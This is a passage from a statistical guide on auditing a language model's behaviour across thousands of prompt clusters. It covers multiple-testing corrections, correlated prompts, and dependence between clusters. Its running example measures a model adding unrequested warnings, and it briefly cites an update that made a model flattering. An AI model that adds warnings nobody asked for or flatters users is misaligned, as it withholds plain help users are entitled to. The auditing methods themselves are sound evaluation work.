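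Two features of screens push the estimate upward. First, counts are whole numbers, so only certain p-values can occur, and λ has to be one of them. In the example, the common choice of λ = 0.5 would give an estimate of 1.23, but a share cannot exceed 1. Second, the base rate is an average, so if the model warns more often than average on some topics, it warns less often on others. Clusters well below the base rate have p-values near 1, which inflate the count. An estimate that is too high only makes the screen more cautious, but it removes the benefit of using the estimate.

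### Weights for size and prior concern

An auditor may care more about some clusters than others. Both corrections allow for this through weights that average 1 across all clusters. The auditor divides each p-value by its cluster's weight, then applies the correction as usual. Under Bonferroni, the null clusters' error probabilities still add up to at most α, because the weights add up to m. The proof for BH also still holds, except that cluster i contributes at most wᵢ·q/m instead of q/m.

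Suppose 500 of the 5,000 clusters concern medicine, and the auditor gives each of them a weight of 9 and every other cluster a weight of 1/9. Under Bonferroni's correction, a medical cluster then needs 13 warnings instead of 15, and any other cluster needs 16. The chance of detecting a true rate of 30% rises from 19% to 42% for medical clusters and falls to 12% for the rest. If the habit turns out to concern cooking, the auditor has lost power, but the error guarantee still holds. The guarantee holds only if the weights don't depend on the counts, so the auditor must set them before seeing the counts.

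Weights are also useful when clusters differ in size. A cluster of four prompts can't pass Bonferroni's cutoff in this screen, because even four warnings out of four give a p-value of 0.0001. It still can't pass with any weight up to 9, so the auditor can give it a weight of zero and share that weight among larger clusters. Very large clusters with strong effects will pass anyway, so extra weight helps most for clusters between these extremes.

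### Alpha-investing and the Slice Finder comparison

The auditor can also test the most promising hypotheses first. *AdaPT* (Lei, 2021) describes such ordered testing as a way to focus power on the early hypotheses. Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, does this with a budget called alpha-wealth. The auditor commits part of the alpha-wealth to each test, loses that part if the test makes no discovery, and gains more for later tests if it does.

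In the usual version of alpha-investing, a failed test at level a reduces the auditor's wealth by a/(1 − a). An auditor who starts with a wealth of 0.05 and tests the first cluster at 0.01 has about 0.04 left if the test fails. If it succeeds, the wealth rises by 0.05 to 0.10. Unlike Bonferroni's correction and BH, this method doesn't require the auditor to know the total number of tests in advance, but testing clusters in a bad order uses up the wealth on null clusters.

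*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* contains an early comparison of all three methods, applied to the slices of data that Slice Finder examines, such as "married people" or "people with a master's degree". A slice becomes a candidate if the model's average loss on it exceeds the loss on all other data by a large enough effect size. Slice Finder then tests the candidates for significance in order of simplicity, size and effect size. Its policy, Best-foot-forward, stakes all the wealth on each test, on the assumption that most true discoveries come early. Under the usual accounting, one non-significant result would then end the search.

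The stated goal is to keep the marginal false discovery rate, E(V)/E(R), at or below α. Foster and Stine's definition adds a constant to the denominator, which is needed because the plain ratio is 1 when every slice is null.

The comparison uses the Census Income data, with 30,000 records and 15 features, and a random forest that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Nobody knows which slices of real data are truly problematic, so in a separate experiment on how accurately the tool finds problem slices, the team created them by choosing slices at random and flipping the labels of their records with 50% probability. The paper doesn't explain how the team decided which slices were truly problematic in the comparison of corrections.

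The paper plots FDR and power for values of α up to 0.01, but its text only ranks the methods. Alpha-investing and BH have higher power and higher FDR than Bonferroni's correction. The paper's sentence actually says that BH is higher than BH, which must be a misprint. Alpha-investing is slightly more accurate than the other two, which the paper attributes to Best-foot-forward.

The same paragraph says that Bonferroni's correction "is conservative and has a high false-discovery rate". The claim about the false-discovery rate can't be right if the p-values are valid. The false discovery proportion is at most 1, and it is zero when there are no false positives, so the FDR can't exceed the FWER, which Bonferroni's correction keeps at or below α. At the largest α in the experiment, its FDR should be 1% or less. The intended term was probably "false negative rate", since a high false negative rate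 would fit both "conservative" and the lower accuracy mentioned next.

It is also possible that the measured FDR really was high. If the comparison counted only planted slices as true, as the accuracy experiment did, real problems already in the data would count as false discoveries. Slice Finder also filters slices by effect size before testing them on the same data. A null slice that passes the filter already looks bad by chance, so its p-value is too small, and the wealth accounting leaves out the slices that the filter removed. Either problem would affect all three methods, so neither explains why Bonferroni's correction would do especially badly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much alpha-investing gains over BH, especially when screening fixed clusters that have no natural order.

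### A claim about one cluster or a list to study

If a screen suggests that a model is overcautious about garden chemicals and an auditor wants to publish that finding, Bonferroni's or Holm's method gives the right guarantee. With probability at least 95%, the list either method produces contains no null clusters, so the auditor may pick any cluster on it to write about. BH doesn't allow this, because the most quotable cluster on its list may be a false discovery. An auditor who had named the garden cluster before the screen could test it alone at 0.05, without correction.

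FDR control suits a list of clusters for further study, because a false lead takes an analyst perhaps an hour to check, while a missed cluster may stay hidden until users find it. *The FDR-Linking Theorem* (2018) reports that researchers in fields such as genomics increasingly see the FDR as the right error rate for tens of thousands of simultaneous tests. *Controlling the false discovery rate in behavior genetics research* (2001) adds that many researchers had dropped corrections altogether because Bonferroni-style control reduced power.

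For such a list, even q = 0.05 may be too strict. At q = 0.20, BH would accept 11 warnings in the running example and flag about 69 real clusters and 7 null ones. That is 13 more real clusters and about five more false leads than at q = 0.05, which seems a good trade if someone will check each flagged cluster on fresh responses.

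## How does dependence between prompts distort the test of a single cluster?

The p-values so far assume that the 40 responses in a cluster are independent. This is doubtful, because clustering puts similar prompts together and a model tends to treat similar prompts alike. If the responses in a cluster are positively correlated, extreme counts are more common than the binomial distribution predicts, and the p-values are too small. Neither Bonferroni's correction nor BH fixes this, since both require valid p-values.

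### How prompts come to share results

Prompts in one cluster can share results in several ways:

- Some are paraphrases of one another. If "Is it safe to mix these weedkillers?" triggers a warning, "Can I combine these weedkillers?" probably does too.
- Programs and language models often write prompts from a template, changing only a name, a task or a number.
- The auditor may have sampled several responses to the same prompt.
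- Several prompts may be turns of one conversation. The model reads its own earlier answers, so a first warning can make a second more likely, or less likely if the model avoids repeating itself.

Such groups are common in published test sets. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly prompts bunch together in 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. On their scale, 0.5 means random scatter and values near 1 mean strong clustering, and all 15 scored above 0.6.

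Whether the grouping matters depends on the claim. If the claim covers only these 40 prompts and the auditor samples each response separately, the responses are independent given the prompts, and the binomial test is safe (if anything, slightly conservative). But the null hypothesis in this screen is about π, the rate over all prompts of this kind. If all 40 prompts come from one template, a high count may be due to an odd template rather than the topic.

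### Variation within and between prompts

Let θᵢ be the probability that the model adds a warning when it answers prompt i. The variance of one response to a randomly chosen prompt splits into two parts:

π(1 − π) = Var(θᵢ) + E[θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)]

The first part comes from differences between prompts, and the second from the randomness of the model's answers to a fixed prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise. More samples per prompt reduce only the prediction noise. The intraclass correlation between responses to the same prompt is the share of the variance that lies between prompts:

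ρ = Var(θᵢ) / (π(1 − π))

Suppose the average warning rate is 10%. If every prompt triggers a warning 10% of the time, ρ is 0 and a second sample from the same prompt is as informative as a sample from a new one. If one prompt in ten always triggers a warning and the others never do, ρ is 1 and a second sample adds no information. If one prompt in five triggers a warning half the time and the others never do, ρ is 0.44.

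Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use the same quantity to measure how consistently an AI agent performs a task. A high value is desirable for their purpose, but for an auditor who samples each prompt repeatedly, it means that most of the samples are redundant.

Mixing up prompts and responses can make a published rate hard to interpret. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reports that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response more harmful than a reference refusal, but Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all. Four in 328 is a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive responses, but nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per response because the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones.

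### The variance inflation

Let Xᵢ be 1 if response i contains a warning and 0 otherwise, and suppose that every pair of responses in the cluster has correlation ρ. Each Xᵢ has variance π(1 − π). There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρπ(1 − π). The variance of the count is therefore

Var(X₁ + … + Xₙ) = nπ(1 − π) + n(n − 1)ρπ(1 − π) = nπ(1 − π) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the variance inflation, which survey statisticians call the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would measure the rate equally well. For n = 40 and ρ = 0.1, the inflation is 4.9, so the effective sample size is about 8. The standard error at the base rate rises from 4.7 percentage points to 10.5.

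As n grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, even a cluster of 4,000 prompts would be worth fewer than ten independent ones.

If only prompts from the same template are correlated, the ρ in the formula is the average over all pairs in the cluster. Five templates with eight prompts each and a correlation of 0.56 within a template give an inflation of 1 + 7 × 0.56, which is again 4.9. Twenty templates with two prompts each would reduce the inflation to 1.56, so the auditor needs more templates.

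### Why a stricter cutoff does not repair the test

A one-sided test at 0.05 flags a cluster whose rate is at least 1.645 standard errors above the base rate. If the true standard error is 2.21 (the square root of 4.9) times the assumed one, the rate only has to exceed the base rate by 0.74 true standard errors. Under the normal approximation, the test then flags a null cluster about 23% of the time.

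At a cutoff of 0.0004, the same calculation gives 3.35 / 2.21 = 1.51 and an error rate of about 6.5%, or about 325 false flags among 5,000 null clusters, where the auditor expects two. The true error rate is about five times the nominal rate at the looser cutoff and about 160 times at the stricter one, so the mistake matters most at the small p-values that multiple-testing corrections rely on.

For exact counts we need a distribution that allows for correlation. The beta-binomial distribution first draws a rate for the whole batch of prompts at random around π, then draws the responses independently at that rate. For 5,000 null clusters that are independent of one another, it gives:

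| Rule | Warnings needed (of 40) | Expected false flags, ρ = 0 | Expected false flags, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, p ≤ 0.05 | 8 | 210 | 870 |
| p ≤ 0.0004 | 12 | 1.9 | 330 |
| Bonferroni, α = 0.05 | 15 | 0.02 | 150 |

BH does even worse than Bonferroni here, because the many small p-values loosen its cutoff until ten warnings are enough to flag a cluster. In most runs it would flag about 540 clusters, all of them null, despite a stated FDR of 5%.

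### Measured correlations

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured correlation in two benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic contains many versions of grade-school math problems, made by changing the names and numbers in a template. For a small math model, the correlation between versions of the same template was about 0.74. The standard deviation of its score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 when ten problems came from each of ten templates. SWE-bench Verified contains software bugs from 12 code repositories. Across 129 submitted systems, the median correlation within a repository was only 0.034.

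*Who Gets Named* (2026) studied when web-connected models name individual people, using 2,400 answers from four models that each answered 120 prompts five times. It found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent answers.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without an adjustment for groups of related questions. The adjustment multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but only by 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. On MGSM, which has each math question in ten languages, the factor was 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on versions of the same question.

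These values translate into very different screens:

| Prompts or responses that share | Correlation | Worth of 40, in groups of five | Worth of 40, in one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A math template (Qiu) | 0.74 | 10 | 1.3 |
| A question in ten languages (Miller) | 0.28 | 19 | 3.3 |
| The exact prompt (*Who Gets Named*) | 0.26 | 20 | 3.6 |
| A code repository (Qiu) | 0.034 | 35 | 17 |

Llewellyn and colleagues studied attack prompts on two small language models and found that the usual methods overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The researchers count each group of similar prompts as a single sample, which is close to a worst case for a screen with one response per prompt.

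Repeated ratings of the same response by the same judge are even more strongly correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings gave less information than two independent ones.

None of these numbers describes unrequested warnings, but they suggest that 0.1 is a plausible average correlation for a cluster with a few templates, and that it could easily be too low. An auditor should estimate the correlation for the behavior being tested.

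### Averages and clustered standard errors

The simplest remedy is to average the results within each independent group and treat the averages as the data. If the auditor sampled each prompt five times and the prompts are otherwise unrelated, each prompt contributes one average, but if prompts share templates, each template contributes one.

The binomial test gives p ≈ 0.0004 for a cluster with 12 warnings in 40 prompts. But those prompts might come from eight templates with five prompts each, where two templates trigger a warning on all five prompts, a third template triggers two warnings, and the other five templates trigger none. The eight template rates then have a mean of 30% and a standard error of 16 percentage points, and a t-test against the 10% base rate gives p ≈ 0.13.

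Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends whenever questions come in related groups, work on the original data. With x̄ as the cluster's observed rate,

SE² = (1/n²) · Σ (sum of Xᵢ − x̄ over group g)², summed over all groups g

The sums, and therefore the standard error, are large when warnings bunch within groups; otherwise the result is close to the ordinary standard error. In the example, the formula gives 15 points, about twice the ordinary 7.2. The formula also works for groups of unequal size and doesn't require an estimate of ρ.

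But the formula needs many groups. Suppose the same 12 warnings were spread evenly, with one or two in each of the eight templates. The clustered standard error would be 3.5 points, half the ordinary one, and the normal approximation would give a p-value below 0.00000001, which is too small to be credible with only eight templates. A t-test on the eight averages gives a more reasonable p-value of about 0.0006, but it assumes that the averages are roughly normal, and at a base rate of 10% with five prompts per template, many of them are exactly zero. With a single template, the deviations always add up to zero, so the standard error is zero whatever the data.

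Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied to Miller in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* with simulations of up to 100 questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation. In small samples, both ordinary and clustered intervals contained the true value less often than they should. The simulations covered confidence levels up to 99.5%. Bonferroni's cutoff in the running example is 500 times stricter, so there is even less reason to trust the approximation there.

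Qiu's SWE-bench tests use 40 tasks, the size of a cluster in the example. They evaluate a related method, the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups from the data. Its 95% intervals contained the target score 91% of the time when the tasks came from eight repositories, 82% for four, 53% for two and never for one. With one repository, intervals that ignored grouping did better, containing the score 83% of the time. Qiu mentions corrections for small numbers of groups, but these still rely on the groups in the sample.

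Estimating the correlation from other data did work. Qiu estimated ρ from earlier submissions and widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the inflation, which raised coverage on SWE-bench to 94–95%, even for one repository. A screen of 5,000 clusters contains many pairs of prompts that share a template, so the auditor can similarly estimate the correlation from all of these pairs and apply it to each cluster.

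The auditor has to estimate ρ from differences within clusters. Otherwise, prompts from one template will also look alike because they share a topic. Qiu uses MATH-500, a set of competition problems, to show how misleading this can be. Treating each combination of subject and difficulty as a source gave ρ = 0.40, and the inflation formula fitted well. But the extra variation disappeared once every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulties.

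### Mixed models

A mixed model estimates the rate and the correlation together. For a response to prompt i from template g, it might assume

log(θ / (1 − θ)) = β + u_g + v_i

where β sets the typical rate for the cluster, and u_g and v_i are random shifts for the template and the prompt. The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present as a general framework for evaluation data with nested groups, fits Bayesian versions of such models. The beta-binomial distribution is a simpler relative with one level of grouping. Kaur recommends it over entering the effective sample size into a binomial formula, because that formula needs a whole number of truly independent trials.

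In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a Bayesian beta-binomial model was the only method with correct coverage at every sample size. However, the simulated data came from the same kind of model that the method assumes, and real templates may not follow a beta distribution. The spread of the random shifts is also hard to estimate from few groups. A conventional fit may then estimate it as zero, which reduces the model to the binomial test, and a Bayesian fit will depend heavily on the prior.

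Accounting for dependence in the p-values also reduces power. If ρ is 0.1 throughout the cluster, the beta-binomial test needs 14 warnings out of 40 instead of 8 to reach p ≤ 0.05, and it detects a true rate of 30% only 38% of the time instead of 94%. Bonferroni's cutoff would require 34 warnings. No analysis of the same responses can recover the lost power, so the auditor has to collect more varied prompts.

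### Paired comparisons and permutation

When the auditor compares two models on the same prompts, part of the problem cancels. Suppose a template that begins "Is it safe to" triggers warnings from both the old and the new model. It raises both counts and leaves the difference alone. The variance of the difference between the two average scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

and the covariance is usually positive, because prompts that trigger one model tend to trigger the other. *Who Gets Named* makes the same point about its four models. Since all of them answered every prompt, the shared prompts make comparisons between models more precise, and applying the inflation of 5.9 would correct in the wrong direction.

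Pairing doesn't cancel the randomness in each model's answers. Wang finds that in paired comparisons this randomness usually exceeds the remaining variation between questions, so averaging several answers per question makes the test more sensitive. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, two models must typically differ by 11 percentage points for p < 0.05 in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data cover only tests whose questions have correct answers, and the analysis doesn't adjust for groups of related questions.

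Groups of prompts that share a template still matter when the new model reacts differently to particular templates. If training made it more cautious only on prompts from the template "Is it safe to", all of those prompts show the same change. The inflation formula then applies to the differences, with ρ as the correlation between differences within a group. Miller's clustered standard error also works on differences, but it still needs many groups.

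Permuting the model labels within prompts avoids the normal approximation. If the two models respond to each prompt with the same probabilities, swapping their answers to a prompt makes no difference to the distribution of the data. The auditor swaps the answers to each prompt at random, recomputes the difference in warnings, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of arrangements, counting the original one, with a difference at least as large as the observed one. If there are several answers per prompt, the auditor shuffles the labels among all of them. (Applying one set of swaps to all clusters at once also preserves dependence between clusters.)

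If each model answers each prompt once, the test uses only the prompts on which the models disagree. Suppose only the new model warns on nine prompts and only the old model warns on one. The p-value is the probability of at least nine heads in ten coin tosses, which is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. Similar prompts don't invalidate this test, because its null hypothesis is that an independent coin toss assigns the labels on each prompt.

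But this shows only that the models differ on some of these 40 prompts. To generalize to the topic, the auditor has to swap whole templates, or whole conversations if the prompts are turns, and assume the templates are a fair sample of the topic. Eight templates allow only 2⁸ = 256 arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 0.004. Even if every template differs in the same direction, the auditor needs at least 11 templates to reach BH's cutoff of about 0.0006 in the running example, and at least 17 to reach Bonferroni's.

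## How does dependence between clusters change the corrections?

Even if the auditor has accounted for similar prompts within each cluster, so that every cluster has a valid p-value, the results of different clusters can still rise and fall together. Bonferroni's guarantee still holds in this case, but the proof for BH relies on independence. Under any correction, dependence also makes the result of a single run harder to interpret.

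### Where the dependence comes from

Some clustering methods put a prompt in more than one cluster. If two clusters of 40 prompts share 20 of them, their counts have a correlation of 0.5. Nested clusters, where one contains all the prompts of another, are an extreme case of this overlap.

Clusters can also share a comparison sample. If the auditor estimates the base rate from a separate set of responses and compares every cluster with that estimate, an unusually low rate in the set makes the rates in all clusters look high. For clusters of n responses and a comparison sample of n₀, the correlation between the z-scores of two null clusters is n/(n + n₀). With clusters of 40, this is 0.2 for a comparison sample of 160 and about 0.01 for one of 4,000.

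On days when the judge is stricter, counts rise in many clusters at once. If the auditor measures the base rate with the same judge on the same day, a uniform change mostly cancels out, but a change that affects only medical topics, for example, doesn't. A mistake that the judge makes on every run biases the p-values, which is a separate problem from dependence.

Finally, one trait can show up in many topics. Training may have made the model wordier, and longer answers may contain more warnings whatever the subject. If the auditor's claim is about this model, those clusters are not null and the flags are correct, but 500 flags amount to one finding. If the claim is about the training method, repeating the experiment means doing a new training run, which may or may not produce the trait. Chance variation in the one run that took place therefore affects all the clusters together.

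### Why the number of false flags varies so much

Dependence leaves the expected number of false flags at m₀ · α, but it can greatly increase the spread around that average. A one-factor model shows this well. Let the z-score of null cluster i be

zᵢ = √ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ

where W is a factor that all clusters share, εᵢ belongs to cluster i alone, and both are standard normal. Any two clusters then have correlation ρ. A test at 0.05 flags the cluster if zᵢ exceeds 1.645, so for a given value w of the shared factor it flags a null cluster with probability

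1 − Φ((1.645 − √ρ · w) / √(1 − ρ))

Suppose a screen tests 5,000 null clusters and ρ = 0.2, which corresponds to a shared comparison sample of 160 responses. The sample contains 16 warnings on average. If it contains only about 8, W is two standard deviations high, each null cluster has a 0.20 probability of being flagged, and the screen flags about 1,000 of them. If it contains about 24, W is two standard deviations low and the screen flags about 11. The average over all runs is still 250, but half of the runs produce fewer than about 165 false flags, and a few runs with far more raise the average.

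The variance of the number of false flags V is

Var(V) = m · α(1 − α) + Σ [P(clusters i and j both flagged) − α²]

with the sum running over all ordered pairs of different clusters. Independent clusters contribute nothing to the sum, and the standard deviation is about 15. With ρ = 0.2 it is about 262. Even with ρ = 0.01 it is about 54, because 5,000 clusters form 12.5 million pairs and tiny covariances add up. Owen (2005), in *Variance of the number of false discoveries*, derives a variance formula from the correlations between the test statistics. It involves every pair of tests, but Owen also gives a method that approximates the variance from a sample of pairs, which would make it practical for a large screen.

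The statistician Bradley Efron pointed out in 2007 that correlation changes the whole histogram of z-scores from one study to the next. In the one-factor model, when W is two standard deviations above its mean, the null z-scores center on 0.89 instead of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.89 instead of 1. An auditor could easily mistake that histogram for evidence that the language model has become more cautious everywhere.

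### When BH still controls the FDR

In 2001, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that BH still holds the FDR at (m₀/m) · q or less under a condition called positive regression dependence. Fithian and Lei (2020), in *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence*, define it as follows. Call a set of possible p-values for the other clusters increasing if raising any of the p-values never leads out of the set. The condition is that, for every null cluster i and every increasing set A,

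P(the other p-values lie in A | pᵢ) never falls as pᵢ rises.

Roughly, a high p-value in a null cluster must never make high p-values in other clusters less likely. This helps BH because a false flag on a list of r clusters adds only 1/r to the false discovery proportion. If a low p-value in a null cluster tends to come with low p-values in other clusters, the list tends to be long whenever it includes that null cluster, so the false flag adds less to the proportion.

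Fithian and Lei note that the condition holds for one-sided tests of normally distributed statistics if no pair is negatively correlated. A screen that tests only for more warnings and compares every cluster with the same sample fits this description, at least approximately.

A screen that sorts the responses themselves into clusters does not meet the theorem's condition. Each response can land in only one cluster, so the cluster counts are negatively correlated. With thousands of small clusters the correlation is negligible (−0.0002 for 5,000 equal ones), but for two clusters that each hold 30% of the responses it is −0.43. The condition also fails for two-sided tests, which look for both more and fewer warnings, if any of the normally distributed statistics are correlated. BH may still control the FDR in these cases, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

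Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the average over runs. To see how much a single run can differ, add 100 real clusters to the one-factor model and give them an average z-score of 3.4, so that BH finds about as many of them in a typical run as in the running example. The other 4,900 clusters are null, and all clusters share the factor:

| Warnings in the comparison sample (of 160) | Real clusters flagged by BH | Null clusters flagged by BH | Null share |
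|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 57 | 0.7 | 1% |
| 12 | 79 | 6 | 8% |
| 8 | 93 | 47 | 34% |

The FDR is below 5%, as the theorem guarantees, but in an unlucky run a third of the list is wrong. In this case, the auditor can at least fix the cause by collecting a larger comparison sample.

Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) measured the same effect in biology in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*. They simulated data on DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, with correlations copied from real measurements. They also shuffled the group labels in real data sets, so that no true differences between groups remained. BH at a level of 5% flagged nothing in more than 95% of the data sets, but in the rest it sometimes flagged as many as 20% of all features. For a set of about 65 metabolites, which are more strongly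 correlated, it flagged about 85% in the worst cases.

BH's guarantee held in these experiments, because when there are no real effects it only requires BH to return an empty list 95% of the time. Even so, hundreds of findings can all be false when clusters are dependent. If the clusters were independent, 1,000 flags at the 0.05 level would be overwhelming evidence that some effects are real, but with ρ = 0.2, chance alone produces that many in about one run in 40.

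For data linking genetic variants to gene activity, Kanduri and colleagues saw long false lists much more often than for any other type of data. They cite an earlier evaluation which found that BH does exceed its stated FDR there. (Their closing paraphrase of positive regression dependence has the direction reversed: it links a low p-value in one place to high p-values elsewhere.)

Estimating the share of null clusters, which made BH less strict in the third section, becomes risky under dependence. Fithian and Lei warn that Storey's estimate can fail badly. If every cluster in the one-factor model is null and W is two standard deviations high, just 16% of the p-values exceed 0.5. The estimated null share is then 0.32, although the true share is 1. The auditor would run BH at 0.16 instead of 0.05 and flag about 100 null clusters instead of few or none. The estimate therefore loosens the correction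 in the runs where chance has already produced too many small p-values.

### The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction

Benjamini and Yekutieli also found a correction that works under any dependence. The auditor runs BH at level q/L, where

L = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

For large m, this is about ln m + 0.58. With 5,000 clusters L is about 9.1, so a screen with q = 0.05 runs BH at about 0.0055. In the running example with independent clusters, the required count rises from 12 warnings to 14, and the number of real clusters found falls from about 56 to about 30. (e-BH, a variant of BH that uses e-values, also allows any dependence but needs no such factor.)

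The factor L guards against an unusual kind of dependence. In the worst case Fithian and Lei describe, the list is always just long enough to include the null cluster. The cluster is therefore flagged whenever any possible cutoff would admit it, and because the list is no longer than necessary, the false flag makes up as large a share of it as possible. Under such dependence, plain BH at 0.05 could have an FDR as high as 45% in a screen of 5,000 clusters. It is hard to think of a screen that would behave like this. Fithian and Lei report a widespread belief that BH is more often too strict than too lenient under the dependence typical of practice, which partly explains why people keep using it where no theorem guarantees FDR control.

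A better practical reason to use the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction is that its stricter cutoff reduces false discoveries in bad runs. In the worst run in the table above, it would flag about 72 real clusters and 3 null ones, compared with 93 and 47 for BH. Kanduri and colleagues recommend it as a compromise because, in their comparison, it made long lists of false discoveries rarer and shorter while finding more real effects than Bonferroni's correction.

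That comparison used only about 160 simulated data sets, about 60 of which were chosen because BH had flagged more than 5% of the null features in them. It shows how the methods behave when BH goes wrong, but not how often that happens. An auditor who mainly fears the rare list with a great many false flags should probably use the stricter correction, and one who will check every flag on fresh responses can probably stay with BH.

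### Shuffling all clusters together

Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when tests overlap. If 5,000 clusters all contained the same prompts, a single test at 0.05 would do. Westfall and Young's method learns from the data how much stricter the cutoff has to be. For a comparison of two models on the same prompts, it works as follows:

1. Swap the two models' answers at random, prompt by prompt, and apply each swap in every cluster that contains the prompt.
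2. Compute the p-values of all clusters and record the smallest.
3. Repeat this many times, say 1,000.
4. Flag the clusters whose original p-value is below all but the lowest 5% of the recorded minima.

If the two models behave identically, the smallest p-value in the real data is another draw from the recorded distribution, so the chance of any false flag is about 5%. Under further assumptions, the FWER stays at about 5% when some clusters have real effects.

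The gain over Bonferroni's correction is often small. In the one-factor model with ρ = 0.2, the exact cutoff for 5,000 clusters is about 0.000015 instead of Bonferroni's 0.00001, and a cluster in the running example would still need 15 warnings. With ρ = 0.5, the cutoff would be about 0.000065, and 14 warnings would be enough.

Shuffling reproduces only some kinds of dependence. It keeps the correlation between clusters that share prompts, but if a template or conversation spans several clusters, the auditor has to swap it as a whole. If the judge was stricter on the day it read the new model's answers, all of that model's counts rise together. Shuffling loses this shared shift because random swaps spread the extra warnings over both models.

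The auditor can check how often the screen produces a long list of false flags by repeating the entire pipeline as a control. Kanduri and colleagues advise analysts to repeat their analysis on data without real effects and count the findings. In a behavior screen, the auditor can sample two sets of responses from the same model, have the judge read them on different days, and run the screen as if they came from different models, so that any flags are false. A handful of such runs would reveal a long list of false flags only if such lists were common, so an auditor worried about a one-in-40 event needs a hundred or more runs.

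### Estimating the null distribution from the screen

If the whole histogram of z-scores has shifted, another remedy is to measure the shift and correct for it using Efron's empirical null. Efron (2004) gives an example with 444 z-values from a drug mutation study. In theory, the null values should follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the central peak of the histogram had a mean of −0.35 and a standard deviation of 1.20. A value of −3 or lower is therefore about ten times as likely under the empirical null (about 0.014) as under the theoretical null (0.0013).

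The method assumes that nearly all clusters near the center of the histogram are null. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) assumes that at least 90% of all cases are null. The auditor fits a normal curve to the central peak and computes p-values from that curve. In the unlucky run with 1,000 false flags, the fitted curve's mean and standard deviation would both be about 0.89, which would raise the cutoff from 1.645 to about 2.37 and bring the number of false flags back to about 250.

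Fitting the null distribution to the data makes the estimates noisier. Efron simulated screens of 1,500 cases and estimated the probability that a case with a z-score of 3.5 is null. The true probability was about 3%. The estimates were typically off by about 10% of their value with the theoretical null and about 40% with the empirical null.

The empirical null can also remove a real change, which is a more serious danger for an auditor. Suppose training raises the rate of unrequested warnings from 10% to 14% on every topic. The z-scores shift by about 0.85, almost exactly as in the unlucky run, and the empirical null would remove the shift. The screen would produce only the usual false flags, although the model had changed on every topic. Broad changes are among the most important for a developer, and the flattery that OpenAI's 2025 update introduced could be one of them.

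The histogram of z-scores can't separate the two explanations. The auditor should therefore first test the overall rate, using a comparison sample large enough to make the shared error small, and then use the empirical null only to identify clusters that stand out from the rest. The published results should state whether a flag supports a claim about the overall rate or about one cluster relative to the rest.

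### Using known correlations

Sometimes the auditor knows the correlations, as when clusters share a comparison sample and the formula n/(n + n₀) gives them. Fithian and Lei use this knowledge in dependence-adjusted BH. BH controls the FDR because each null cluster contributes at most q/m to it. Under dependence the contribution can be smaller or larger, so their procedure sets a separate cutoff for each cluster that brings the contribution back to q/m.

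For cluster i, the procedure first removes from the other z-scores the part that zᵢ predicts, and holds the remainder fixed. It then varies zᵢ as if the cluster were null. For each value, it calculates whether the cluster would be flagged and how long the list would be. This gives the cluster's expected contribution to the FDR, and the procedure loosens or tightens the cutoff accordingly. Fithian and Lei call this step conditional calibration. The procedure must sometimes then remove clusters from the list at random, which could include one with a tiny p-value. Fithian and Lei dislike this and identify versions that never require it.

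Under a slightly stronger form of positive regression dependence, their procedure flags everything that BH flags and sometimes more. Under any dependence, a second version flags everything that the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction flags and sometimes more, provided the auditor can still do the calibration. Both versions control the false discovery proportion only on average over runs. Fan, Han and Gu (2012), in *Estimating False Discovery Proportion Under Arbitrary Covariance Dependence*, instead estimate that proportion for the run at hand, using the main factors that the tests share. With such an estimate, the auditor could see in the unlucky run that far more than 5% of the list was false.

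Methods that rely on a model of the dependence fail if the model is wrong, as in a well-known case from brain imaging. Functional MRI researchers test thousands of voxels, which are small cubes of brain volume, and often report groups of neighboring active voxels, also called clusters. Neighboring voxels are correlated, so chance produces such groups too, and the software uses a model of the correlation to calculate how large a group must be to be significant. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested the standard methods on scans of 499 healthy people at rest, so any "activation" was false. They ran 3 million random group analyses at a nominal FWER of 5%. The methods were stricter than necessary for single voxels, but they found false clusters in more than 5% of analyses, mainly because the correlation between voxels did not fall off with distance along the Gaussian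 curve that the software assumed.

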